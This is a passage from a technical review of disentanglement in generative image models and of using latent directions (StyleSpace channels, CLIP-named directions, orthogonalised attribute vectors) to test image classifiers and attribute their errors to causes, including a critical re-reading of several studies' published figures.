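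The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The seed had enough effect that a run with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings.

The team also looked for ways to pick out the good runs without labels. Quantities available during training, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings that had worked best on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the disentanglement score stayed the same. On a different data set this fell to 59.3%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *A Sober Look*, the longer study, added photographs of a robotic arm, and the figure was 59.6%.

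Two engineers who train the same generator on the same photographs may therefore end up with codes that mean different things, and they would need labelled images to find out whether they had. The exact percentages come from small models of simple pictures and may not carry over to a large generator of street scenes, but the theorem does not depend on the size of the model.

### What labels restore

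Labels help, but they may guarantee less than a tester expects. Shu and colleagues analysed three kinds of supervision for a single factor, such as the height of the sun: a label on each image, pairs of images with the same sun height, and pairs ranked by which sun is higher. If training fully succeeds, each guarantees consistency, but none guarantees restrictiveness. The generator will put the sun at the specified height, but it may also reduce the traffic when it lowers the sun.

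Restrictiveness requires either pairs of images that differ only in the height of the sun, or labels for all the other factors too. If consistency holds for every factor, the whole model is disentangled. Such pairs are hard to find among street photographs, because two pictures of a street rarely differ in just one respect.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on pictures of 3D shapes, each with supervision for only one of the two properties of one factor, and found that the properties were still strongly correlated. The labels cannot account for this correlation, so it must come from the models' inductive biases. Shu and colleagues believe it has misled many researchers into thinking that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

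### Correlated photographs

Factors in real photographs are seldom independent. Umbrellas appear with rain. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of foot length and body height. People can easily imagine changing one without the other, but a model trained on photographs may learn a single code for "size".

When the factors are independent, disentangled codes are one of many solutions that fit the data equally well. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are correlated, disentangled codes fit worse if the model draws its codes independently, as VAEs and StyleGAN do. Disentangled codes drawn independently would produce rare combinations, such as short people with very large feet, more often than they occur in the data. A model that matches the data exactly therefore has to mix the factors in its codes.

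The team confirmed this in a study of 4,260 models. In one set of synthetic images, they correlated object size with viewing angle, then measured how hard it was to separate the two factors in the learned codes. The entanglement score was 0.38 for the strongest correlation, 0.13 for the weakest and 0.08 for none, while other pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09. With strong correlation, one code typically changed size and angle together along the trend, and another changed them in opposite directions over a narrower range, much like u and v. Standard scores that average over all factors did not reveal the problem.

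Using a hundred labels for the two factors after training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Ten thousand labels reduced it only to 0.15, still about twice the value for other pairs of factors. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked much better and often gave a perfect DCI disentanglement score, however strong the correlation. But the researchers could build these image pairs only because they knew every factor of their synthetic images.

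In the same study, a model trained on strongly correlated images could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that it had never seen. A tester's search might therefore reach a rare combination even if changing any single code would not produce it.

### Assumptions that make the codes recoverable

The theorem concerns arbitrary generators and data, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real ones may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. Theorists have since looked for assumptions under which the images determine the codes, a property called identifiability. One older approach, which *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews, uses a variable recorded with each image, such as the time it was taken. This works if the codes are independent of each other once the time is known, and if their distribution varies enough with time.

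Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, need no extra variable. Their main assumption is that different factors change the image in orthogonal ways:

(∂G/∂z_i) · (∂G/∂z_j) = 0 for any two different factors i and j

To check this condition for sun and fog, one would raise the sun very slightly and list the change in every pixel, then do the same for the fog. Multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products must give zero. Under this and some technical conditions, if the factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, the images determine the codes except for their order and the scale on which each code measures its factor, which may be stretched unevenly.

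The result does not cover the sun-and-fog example, because both of its factors are normally distributed. If equal steps in z1 and z2 change the pixels by the same amount, u and v also satisfy the orthogonality condition.

A second theorem in the same paper allows correlated factors if every combination of their values can occur. Street photographs probably violate both assumptions. Fog and glare reduce the contrast of many of the same pixels, so their effects are unlikely to be orthogonal. Some combinations of values also never occur, such as heavy rain and a dry road.

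In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) assumes that the codes come from a mixture of several normal distributions and that the generator consists of finitely many pieces, each a linear map plus a constant. Many common neural networks have this form. Under further conditions, the images determine the generator up to a single affine map, meaning a linear mixing of all the codes plus a shift. This does not give a tester named controls, because u and v are such a mixing of z1 and z2. To recover the individual codes, Wu also has to assume that they are independent within each normal distribution in the mixture. The theorem treats the exact distribution of images as known, whereas a real generator learns from a finite set of photographs.

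### Do real generators have the right biases?

The best evidence for useful inductive biases comes from an experiment by Simon and colleagues. The encoder of a standard VAE adds separate random noise to each code, which favours codes with orthogonal effects. The experiment replaced this noise with a more flexible kind that removes the preference but keeps the pressure towards independent codes. On pictures of 3D shapes, the average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. So the preference for orthogonal effects helps VAEs disentangle, not the pressure towards independence that researchers had usually credited. StyleGAN probably has helpful biases too, since its style values became fairly disentangled without labels.

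Even with a helpful bias, a tester can't assume that a particular generator has learned the right codes. The average of 0.53 had a spread of 0.30 across ten seeds, and the bias works best on data such as simple 3D shapes. When factors are correlated, training can favor entangled codes.

The tester will need some labelled images in any case to name the codes. If every labelled image with a low sun also has fog, the tester cannot tell from the labels which of the two a code controls. The labelled set therefore has to include low sun in clear air and fog under a high sun, even if such scenes are rare in the training photographs.

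## Directions in a generator's latent space as search parameters

A channel is the simplest kind of latent direction, because moving along it changes one number in the latent code. Other directions change many numbers at once in fixed proportions. StyleSpace has 9,088 channels, and finding out what each one does to a street scene would take a great many labelled images. Testers can avoid most of this work by first measuring which channels make the system under test perform worse, and then naming the effects of only those.

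### Ranking channels by gradient

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, a workshop paper, tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. They took MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of digits, left half of it clean, and blurred the other half and added noise. They trained a StyleGAN2 and a classifier on the result, then searched as follows:

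1. Generate many images of each digit. The digit is an input of the generator, so the true label comes with the image.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the classifier's score for the true digit with respect to every channel, that is, how fast the score changes with a small change in the channel.
3. Average the gradients over all images, or over all images of one digit, and rank the channels by the result.
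4. Start from the average style code of a digit and shift one high-ranking channel in the direction that lowers the score, until the score for the true digit is down to 0.50. The image at this point is a corner case.
5. Look at the images along the way and describe what changes.

Averaging favours channels that have the same effect on most images. A channel that lowers the score on half of the images and raises it on the other half has an average near zero, but it would make a poor triggering condition anyway. The values of the three top channels differed clearly between images that the classifier got right and images that it got wrong, while the values of three random channels did not. But a gradient only describes the effect of very small steps. When Le Coz and colleagues made larger shifts from the average digits, some of the high-ranking channels had no effect on the classification, so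 they skipped those channels.

The ten most influential channels received only four descriptions. Channels 1 to 3 seemed to add noise, 4, 5 and 10 deformed the digit, 6 to 8 hid part of it, and 9 made it fainter. Three channels share the description "noise", which does little harm because a tester can set all three, but they may not produce the same kind of noise. None of the descriptions includes blur, although half of the training images were blurred. Every noisy training image was also blurred, so a channel that looks like noise may well add blur too.

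Some of the corner cases are not failures. For the digit 4, they show noise or a distorted shape. For the digit 3, several channels turned the image into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so a classifier that no longer reports a 3 is correct.

### Detect: one channel at a time

Detect, the test generator that Chen and colleagues developed, handles a change of the true label explicitly. They studied it mainly on two classifiers that decide whether the person in a portrait wears glasses. One is a ResNet, a convolutional network, and they trained all of its layers on the task. The other is SWAG, a vision transformer whose pretrained main part they left frozen, so that only two final layers learned the task. Both are right on more than 99% of test photographs. For each randomly generated face, Detect goes through these steps:

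1. Estimate how sensitive the classifier's output is to each of the 9,088 channels. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each fine layer.
2. Shift one of these channels by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence, leave the others alone, and generate the new image.
3. Apply the confidence oracle, which keeps the channel if the logit (the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability) falls by more than 40%.
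4. Show a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, the old image, the new image and a map of the differences. Ask it whether glasses have appeared or disappeared, and take the majority answer over several images. The channel counts as relevant to the task if they have, and as spurious if they have not.
5. For relevant channels, apply the misclassification oracle, which looks for the smallest shift that flips the classifier's answer. The vision-language model then labels the new image.

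Detect needs two oracles because a classifier of glasses should change its answer when the glasses disappear, but not when the eyebrows move.

In a trial on 50 faces, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of screening the channels. Plain gradients took 5.5 seconds per face. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over ten slightly noisy copies of the code, took 5.8 seconds. Changing each channel in turn and watching the output took 140 seconds, though it needs no access to the classifier's internals. The channels selected by plain gradients lowered the logit by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.58 for SmoothGrad and 0.06 for the third method. The standard deviations were more than twice the averages.

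A channel can pass the confidence oracle without causing any error. A logit of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability of glasses. If the logit falls to just under 3, Detect records an influential channel, but the classifier still puts the probability at about 95% and gives the right answer. In this scheme, "spurious" therefore means that an irrelevant change moves the output a lot, whether or not the classifier fails.

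### Mimicry: mixing whole codes

Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present a search called Mimicry that changes much more of the image at once. It generates an image of one class, checks which class the system under test ranks second, and generates an image of that class too. Then it mixes the two codes layer by layer:

w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w₁

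Here w₀ and w₁ are the two codes, and κ is a list with one weight per layer. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights until the system gives both classes about the same probability.

The weights have no meaning apart from the two random codes. A weight of 0.3 in the fourth layer changes the image one way when the codes give a blue car and a white truck, and another way with a different pair, so the weight can't be the setting of a nameable control. The true label of a mixed image is also often unclear. Weissl and colleagues showed people mixtures of ImageNet classes, drawn from ten kinds of fish and birds. Participants recognised some class 71% of the time, but they recognised the original class only 19% of the time and the second class 6%.

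When Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on the glasses task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test and Mimicry took 97. Detect's images also stayed much closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42, where 1 means identical. For YOLOv8, a widely used object detector that they tested on cars, Detect's similarity was again higher (0.76 against 0.33), but Mimicry got closer to the point where the detector's decision flips. For dog breeds, neither method got clearly closer to that point. Chen and colleagues suspect that the car detector is robust enough to require coarser changes.

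The result for cars suggests a general limit of shifting one channel at a time. If a failure requires both a low sun and dark clothing, shifting the channel that lowers the sun can cause the failure only in images where the clothing is already dark, and the tester learns nothing about the clothing's role.

Chen and colleagues justify working in StyleSpace by its higher disentanglement score than W (0.75 against 0.54). But Mimicry gives each layer its own mixture, so its codes lie in W+, a larger space with a separate W code for every layer. Wu and colleagues compared StyleSpace with W+ on a different set of images and found a smaller gap (0.63 against 0.54). Chen and colleagues report no scores for their car and dog generators. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) finds StyleSpace more disentangled in StyleGAN3 too, but cautions that attribute classifiers trained only on aligned faces have trouble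 with unaligned ones. Nobody aligns street scenes, so disentanglement scores for them may be harder to obtain and less reliable.

### Who names the direction?

The vision-language model in Detect sorts channels but does not name them. In the prompt they print, Chen and colleagues ask the model only whether glasses were added or removed, and tell it to ignore lighting and colour. The paper names the most prominent spurious channels, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the names: eyebrow height, clothing and frame style for the ResNet; face width and exposure for SWAG; and colour saturation, contrast and "bronze tint" for the car detector. A name can also fit an image without identifying a condition on the road, since a "bronze tint" could come from paint, evening light or the camera's colour balance.

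Chen and colleagues checked the vision-language models against 1,069 answers from 69 crowd workers. On whether a finished image shows glasses, all but one model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The models had more difficulty deciding whether a channel had changed the glasses. The results support using the models for labeling and, with more caution, for judging relevance. The study did not test whether a model and a person would describe a spurious change in the same words.

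Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) did test this with people in *Explaining in Style*. Their method, StylEx, also looks for StyleSpace channels that affect a classifier, but it trains the generator together with the classifier. The generator receives the classifier's output during training, which penalizes differences between the classifier's responses to a photograph and to the generated image that reproduces it. The researchers showed people animations of a single channel changing, for classifiers of faces and of cats and dogs, and asked them to describe the change in one to four words. For every StylEx channel except one, all the descriptions had a word in common. The same was true for fewer than half of the channels that the researchers selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2 using Wu and colleagues' method.

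Training the generator with the classifier also affects which failures a search can reach. Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten channels flipped the classifier's decision, with and without this training. The rates were 94% with it and 93% without for perceived age, 91% and 58% for sick and healthy leaves, and 100% and 0% for an eye disease visible in retinal photographs. The last rate was 0% because the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes. A tester who uses an off-the-shelf generator may therefore find no failure direction only because the generator never learned the feature involved. Training with the classifier addresses this, but *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) objects that each new classifier then needs a new generator.

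Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, automate the naming. They use CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. After a search has found a direction, their program works out its name like this:

1. Generate pairs of images, before and after moving along the direction.
2. For each pair, subtract CLIP's numbers for the first image from those for the second.
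3. For each candidate word, subtract CLIP's numbers for "an image of a face" from those for "an image of a face, smiling", and so on.
4. Rank the words by how well their differences match the image differences, averaged over all pairs.

GPT-4 writes the list of candidate words for each kind of object. Some word always scores highest, even if no word describes the direction. The leading scores can be close. On two pairs of faces where the most obvious change was lipstick, "lipstick" scored 0.127, "full lips" 0.111 and "lip gloss" 0.102. For a model that divides images into regions, the top words were "dirt road" (0.085), "potholes/roadworks" (0.079) and "snow-covered road" (0.065). An engineer could look for any of these three conditions in recorded footage, but the scores give little reason to prefer one to the others.

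Wang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers in which they had planted a weakness. They trained one classifier of perceived gender on 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women and only 100 images of each opposite combination, so that it would rely on smiles. The program ranked "smiling" first. It also ranked "lipstick" first for a glasses classifier meant to rely on lipstick. For an age classifier meant to rely on bangs (hair over the forehead), it ranked "brown hair" first and "bangs" second. Wang and colleagues then found that 86% of the brown-haired people in the training data had the label "young", and concluded that the program had found a second, unplanned weakness. They may well be right, but if the edits changed the bangs and the hair colour together, CLIP would output both words even if the classifier responded to only one.

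Getting the same name from another generator is better evidence that the name is stable. Wang and colleagues searched for weaknesses of a cat-and-dog classifier with StyleGAN and, separately, with a diffusion model. The same six of 88 attributes ranked highest in both searches, including green eyes, vertical pupils and pointed ears. Only the names can match, because each generator has its own latent space and directions can't carry over from one to the other. However, CLIP assigned the names both times, so any naming mistake it makes would appear in both searches.

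### Do the same channels matter on other images?

Detect's formal definition of a spurious feature requires just one pair of images that differ only in that feature and get clearly different outputs. One pair is not evidence that the effect recurs, but Chen and colleagues' published counts give some idea of how often Detect's channels matter again on other images. They ran 88 random faces through each classifier.

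| | ResNet | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that mattered on at least one image | 236 | 450 |
| Channels that mattered on more than one | 94 | 60 |
| Of these, counted as relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Of these, counted as spurious | 36 | 56 |
| Counted as both (calculated) | 10 | 35 |

For the ResNet, 142 of the 236 channels mattered on only one image, and for SWAG, 390 of 450 (87%) did. Even the other channels mattered rarely. The other 94 ResNet channels account for 415 influential images, about 4.4 per channel, and the other 60 SWAG channels for 168, or 2.8 per channel. These averages are roughly 5% and 3% of the 88 starting faces. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because Detect shifts a channel only on faces where that channel passes the screening. Chen and colleagues also used a setting that keeps generated faces close to the average, which improves image quality but makes the sample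 less varied than real faces.

A channel with a low rate may still be useful, because it may matter only in combination with something else in the image. To find out, a tester would have to compare the images where the channel mattered with those where it did not, and three or four cases are too few for that.

The table also lists more relevant and spurious channels than there are channels in total, with 104 against 94 for the ResNet and 95 against 60 for SWAG. If every channel has at least one label, 10 ResNet channels and 35 SWAG channels must have both. This conflicts with the majority vote, which should give each channel a single label, and with the formal definitions, under which a feature that changes the true label even once is relevant and cannot be spurious. Most likely, the table counts labels image by image, so a channel that removed the glasses from one face and raised the eyebrows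 on another appears in both rows. The vision-language model may also have judged similar changes differently.

More than half of the SWAG channels that recurred had no stable relation to glasses, the only attribute anyone checked. A channel name such as "eyebrow height" would need to be accurate for every face, which is a stricter requirement.

The double counting also affects the paper's main comparison. Chen and colleagues define the relevance ratio as the share of influential channels that are relevant. They report 0.65 (68 of 104) for the ResNet and 0.41 (39 of 95) for SWAG, and conclude that SWAG relies more on spurious features. But both denominators include the double-counted channels twice. If each channel counts once, the ratios are 0.72 and 0.65, and most of the difference disappears. If only channels that were never spurious also count as relevant, the ratios are 0.62 and 0.07,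 a much larger difference than the paper reports. The image counts support the paper's conclusion, since 329 of the ResNet's 415 influential images involved a relevant change, compared with 55 of SWAG's 168. The ratio depends too much on how one treats the double-counted channels to establish that conclusion.

Other searches look for directions that have a consistent effect across many images from the start. StylEx increases and decreases each channel on every image in a set, averages the effects, and discards a channel if both changes push the classifier the same way on average. Wang and colleagues learn several directions from many images at once, but each image helps to train only the direction that affects it most, so a direction may apply to only some of the images. A safety engineer would need to know how often a direction causes a failure on newly drawn images while people continue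 to give that direction the same name, but neither paper reports this.

### Starting from a word

The naming problem is smaller if the tester chooses the words first. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) converts a phrase such as "a face with eyeglasses" into a direction in StyleSpace. CLIP encodes "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face" as vectors, and the difference between them represents the eyeglasses. A table computed beforehand records how changing each StyleSpace channel shifts the CLIP encoding of the generated images. The program combines the channels whose shifts resemble the eyeglasses difference into one direction and drops those only weakly related to the phrase.

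The search then adjusts one weight per phrase to push the classifier towards the wrong answer, while penalties keep the overall image similar and the true class unchanged. For a single phrase, the result is a sensitivity score:

h = average over images of |f(x) − f(x̂)|

where f is the classifier's output, x the original image and x̂ the image at the worst setting found for that phrase. Averaging over many images makes this much better evidence of recurrence than a single pair. But the search may move in either direction, and the score ignores the sign of the change. A high score for "bangs" means that the age classifier responds to bangs, without showing whether adding or removing them causes the errors. A triggering condition has to specify which.

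Luo and colleagues also planted weaknesses in classifiers, and the planted attribute always had the highest measured sensitivity. For an age classifier with a planted reliance on bangs, they repeated the analysis with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled attributes. Bangs again ranked first, but the classifier's measured sensitivity to the other attributes was lower. They think this is because AttGAN separates the attributes better. If so, part of the sensitivity that their own method reported for those other attributes was due to leakage between attributes.

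They measured leakage directly on 1,000 images, using CLIP to score every attribute before and after each edit. The intended attribute usually changed most, which is encouraging. But they had also used CLIP to choose the directions, so both stages would miss any side effect that CLIP doesn't detect. A separate model or human annotators would be a better check on a direction for "low sun".

Because every direction has a phrase, the search can combine several directions and still produce a readable result. Searching over five attributes, including bangs, blond hair and pale skin, flipped the age classifier's answer on 62% of images, and adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised that to 91%. A set of weights on named directions could express a conjunction such as low sun with dark clothing, which a search over single channels would miss. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that users need to know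 the field well enough to suggest the relevant attributes. The search won't test clothing, for example, unless someone suggests it.

### Diffusion latents and sparse autoencoders

Diffusion models have no StyleSpace, so researchers have to find or build a code space with useful directions. Wang and colleagues used the activations in the middle of the diffusion model's denoising network, but found that this space could not express every change they wanted. *DiffEx* (2025), a method for microscope images of cells, instead combines the output of an image encoder with the classifier's prediction. It then learns directions by rewarding edits for resembling other edits made along the same direction. This addresses a basic condition for naming a direction, which is that it should do the same thing to different images.

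In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) edit an image's CLIP embedding and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. They keep the original image's noise code, which is meant to preserve background and texture, so each edit produces a matched pair of original and edited images. If labels are available, they rotate the embedding space so that its axes line up with the labelled attributes. Otherwise they use the directions along which the embeddings vary most, though they note that these may not correspond to concepts. People have to look at the edited images to find out whether they do.

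A team needs to do the naming only once, because the directions belong to CLIP and not to the system under test. It can group the edited images for each direction, name the groups, and reuse the names for every classifier it tests. On a simple test with grey squares, the method produced about 64 edited images per second, compared with between 0.02 and 3 for older methods. However, only 17.5% of its edits on that test changed both the classifier's answer and the actual content of the image, compared with 36% for the best older method.

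In their later work on diffusion models, Weissl and colleagues stop using shared directions. Their program optimises a small added network separately for each test case until the image makes the system fail. A tester cannot apply the adjustment for one image to the next, so the method gives no reusable setting to name.

Sparse autoencoders are another source of directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input, in the hope that each nonzero number, or feature, stands for one concept. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that such features can steer a diffusion model's images, which would make them usable as controls. *FailSAE* (2026) applies the technique to the vision part of a vision-language model to predict the model's failures. Its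 directions lie inside the system under test, so a tester has to find matching directions in a generator before using them to generate images. *FailSAE* has 49,152 directions, more than five times as many as StyleSpace has channels, and describes each one only as a candidate concept.

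## Entangled directions and the attribution of cause

A tester can use labelled images to look for the latent direction that corresponds to a chosen attribute. For example, people rate a few thousand generated faces for hair length, and a program fits a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent code. The direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest is called "hair length". But women in most portrait collections have longer hair than men, so moving along this direction often makes the face look more feminine too. If a classifier then makes more mistakes, the tester may blame hair length for an effect of perceived gender.

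### How a hair direction picks up gender

A linear model divides the latent space with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, that has most short-haired faces on one side and most long-haired faces on the other. The boundary's normal is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. The hair score of a code z is its dot product with h, the normal of the hair boundary, and its gender score is its dot product with g, the normal of the gender boundary.

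Suppose a latent space has only two dimensions, with a hair-length direction h = (1, 0) and a gender direction g = (0.6, 0.8), where a higher gender score means a more feminine face. A step of length 1 along h raises the hair score by 1 and the gender score by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If a classifier's error rate rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of gender score and does not depend on hair, the step raises the error rate by 6 points. A tester who relies on the direction's name will conclude that long hair causes errors.

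Better labels might not remove the overlap. If the codes come from a standard normal distribution, as in an ordinary GAN, the correlation between two scores across random codes equals the dot product of their unit normals. A generator that reproduces a correlation of 0.6 between hair length and gender will therefore have unit normals with a dot product of 0.6, as long as the linear models are accurate.

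Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, derived this relation and checked it against PGGAN, an older face generator without StyleGAN's intermediate spaces. An attribute classifier scored 500,000 PGGAN images. The dot product was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses. The correlations between the classifier's scores were similar, at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.35. PGGAN was trained on celebrity portraits, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

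### Subtracting the overlap

Shen and colleagues propose a correction that they call conditional manipulation. It subtracts from the hair normal the part that points along the gender normal:

h − (h · g)g = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Moving along the corrected direction leaves the gender score unchanged, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. The corrected vector has length 0.8 and becomes (0.8, −0.6) when rescaled to length 1, so a step of length 1 increases hair length by only 0.8. The tester therefore needs a step 1.25 times as long to change hair length as much as before.

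For normals with a dot product of r, the step has to be 1/√(1 − r²) times as long, which is 2.3 times for r = 0.9 and 7.1 times for r = 0.99. At r = 1 the subtraction leaves nothing, so the tester can't change one attribute without changing the other.

Longer steps lead to less typical codes, which occurred rarely or never in the generator's training. Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one in a million random codes lie more than 5 units out along any given direction. When they moved faces more than 5 units from the gender boundary, the results no longer looked like the same person. A tester who wants a hair change of 3 units must move 3.75 units if r is 0.6, but 6.9 units if r is 0.9.

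Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, extend the correction to many attributes at once and call it orthogonalisation. Each direction should be perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes, but their published procedure guarantees this only for the last attribute listed. It first converts the normals, in order, into a set of mutually perpendicular vectors, then removes from each normal its components along the other attributes' vectors. If hair comes first and gender second, these vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hair normal has no component along (0, 1), so it stays at (1, 0), and moving along it still raises the gender score by 0.6 per step. If gender comes first, the procedure gives the correct hair direction, (0.64, −0.48).

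The sample images in the paper show less change in gender after orthogonalisation, so the team's code may have differed from the published procedure. Anyone who implements the procedure should check the dot products afterwards.

### Perpendicular directions can still leak

Shen and colleagues found that conditional manipulation does not help in W, StyleGAN's intermediate space. The attribute directions there were already almost perpendicular, so the subtraction removed almost nothing, yet making a face older still tended to add glasses. They explain that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses but is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. Codes in W don't follow a normal distribution, so the dot product of two directions there doesn't show how strongly the attributes are correlated.

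A tester therefore has to measure leakage on the images. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a longer study of the same method, did this by scoring 2,000 faces per generator before and after each edit. In PGGAN, the eyeglasses direction raised the score for looking male by 0.37, its largest effect, and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24. It also raised the age score by 0.19, whereas the age direction raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.08. The dot product of two normals cannot reveal this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. In W, the age direction barely changed the gender score (0.03) but raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20.

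The classifier behind these scores covered only five attributes, so a change in hairstyle or jewellery would not appear in the results.

### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to know what causes the errors of gender classifiers, which guess from a portrait whether a person is male or female. Their method has people check the generator's work at two points:

1. Generate 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2. Five people rate each face for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and how fake it looks.
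2. Fit a hyperplane for each attribute and orthogonalise the directions.
3. Draw a random code and move it onto the boundaries of all the attributes under study, which gives a face that is neutral in each of them.
4. From there, move along the directions to fixed scores and generate an image at each combination. The resulting grid of matched faces is a transect.
5. Have people rate every image in the transects for the same eight properties.
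6. Run the classifiers on the images, count an error where a classifier disagrees with the people, and estimate how each attribute affects the errors.

In step 4, the program divides each step length by the dot product of the direction and the attribute's normal. With the numbers from the hair example and a direction of length 1, it divides by 0.8, so each step becomes 1.25 times as long.

The main experiment used 1,000 transects of eight images each, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female face. Together with the first 5,000 faces, this came to 13,000 images and about 520,000 ratings. Collecting the ratings took around ten hours, and annotators were paid 1.2 cents per rating, or about $6,200 in total.

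Shen and colleagues had used a classifier for the labels in step 1. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided this because a classifier that has learned to associate long hair with women would pass that association on to the directions. The ratings in step 5 are needed because the edits don't always work. In one transect, raters saw a man where the program was meant to produce a woman, and the team took the raters' answer as the truth.

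The team then removed images that looked fake or that people could not clearly assign to one of the two groups for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. Excluding children and teenagers left 5,335. These removals must have left many transects incomplete. The published analysis compares groups of images instead of the matched faces within each transect. The matching still helps to balance the groups, but removing images can reintroduce differences between them that affect the results.

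### Two explanations for the same errors

The team trained two classifiers on different collections of faces and tested them on both the transects and photographs. The photographs followed the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa that an earlier study had used to test commercial systems. On these photographs, all the classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women than on other groups, which suggests that gender and skin colour cause the errors.

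On the transects, both classifiers again made more errors on women, especially those with short hair. Skin colour had no consistent effect when gender and hair length were held constant. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the photographs gave a different result because hair length and skin colour are correlated in them. Almost no light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so errors caused by short hair fall mostly on dark-skinned women.

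The two explanations imply different changes to the training set. The photographs suggest adding dark-skinned women, while the transects suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours, more children, and possibly older people.

To separate the attributes further, the team fitted a logistic regression to the ratings:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability of an error, and each x is 1 if the image belongs to a category such as "long hair" or "beard" and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β for a category estimates its covariate-adjusted effect, meaning its effect when all the other categories stay the same. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate from 5% to 12.5%.

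*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* gives the effect sizes only as a bar chart, on an axis from −1.5 to 1.5. Facial hair has the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and make-up, then the age groups and facial expressions. Skin colour has the smallest effect, which the paper calls negligible. The experiment therefore reproduces the effect of gender found in the photographs but not that of skin colour, and it adds effects of hair length, age and facial hair.

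The regression uses the attributes that people saw, not those the generator was supposed to change. This matters for men's hair, where the direction for longer hair sometimes also added a beard, probably because long-haired men in the training photographs often have one. A simple comparison of men with shorter and longer hair showed almost no difference in errors, and Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the beards are part of the reason. A beard makes a man easier to recognise as a man, which could cancel out the effect of long hair. Leakage can therefore hide a cause as well as suggest a false one, and a control may seem harmless only because of its side effects.

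### The premises of the causal reading

Balakrishnan and colleagues name three conditions for reading a coefficient as a causal effect. The model has to include every relevant attribute, its linear form has to fit reasonably well, and it must leave out any attribute that the one being studied influences.

Earrings violate the condition about relevant attributes. After collecting the ratings, the team noticed that turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings are therefore a hidden confounder, because they vary with the attribute under study and may affect the errors, but are missing from the analysis. A classifier that takes earrings as a sign of a woman would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could mask a real effect of skin colour. This puts the experiment's most surprising result in doubt. The team could have people rate earrings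 and orthogonalise against them, but only because someone noticed them. Subtle image artefacts can also sway a classifier without anyone seeing them.

The linear form is a problem when the effect of one attribute depends on another. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the gap in errors between men and women was fairly steady for younger and middle-aged adults but different for children, teenagers and older people. They therefore left out the children and teenagers.

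The same problem affects triggering conditions that combine two features. In the invented pedestrian example, a logistic regression with one coefficient for low sun and one for dark clothing would predict a failure rate of about 47% for both together, instead of 65%, and about 19% for low sun alone, instead of 6.7%. Adding a term for the product of the two attributes solves this, but the tester has to think to add it.

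The rule against including influenced attributes is hard to follow with a single regression. Beards and make-up depend on gender, so including them removes from the gender coefficient any effect that works through them. Leaving them out would distort the hair-length coefficient, because the hair direction also adds beards. The published model includes all the attributes, so its gender coefficient is best read as the effect of gender apart from beards, make-up and the other attributes in the model. A tester who wants the total effect of gender needs a separate regression.

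### Attributes that belong together

Some side effects of an edit are correct. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of making a woman in a portrait look older. Her gender should stay the same even if most older people in the training photographs are men, but her hair may well turn grey, because age affects hair colour. Orthogonalising the age direction against those for gender and hair colour would keep her gender the same but also prevent the grey hair.

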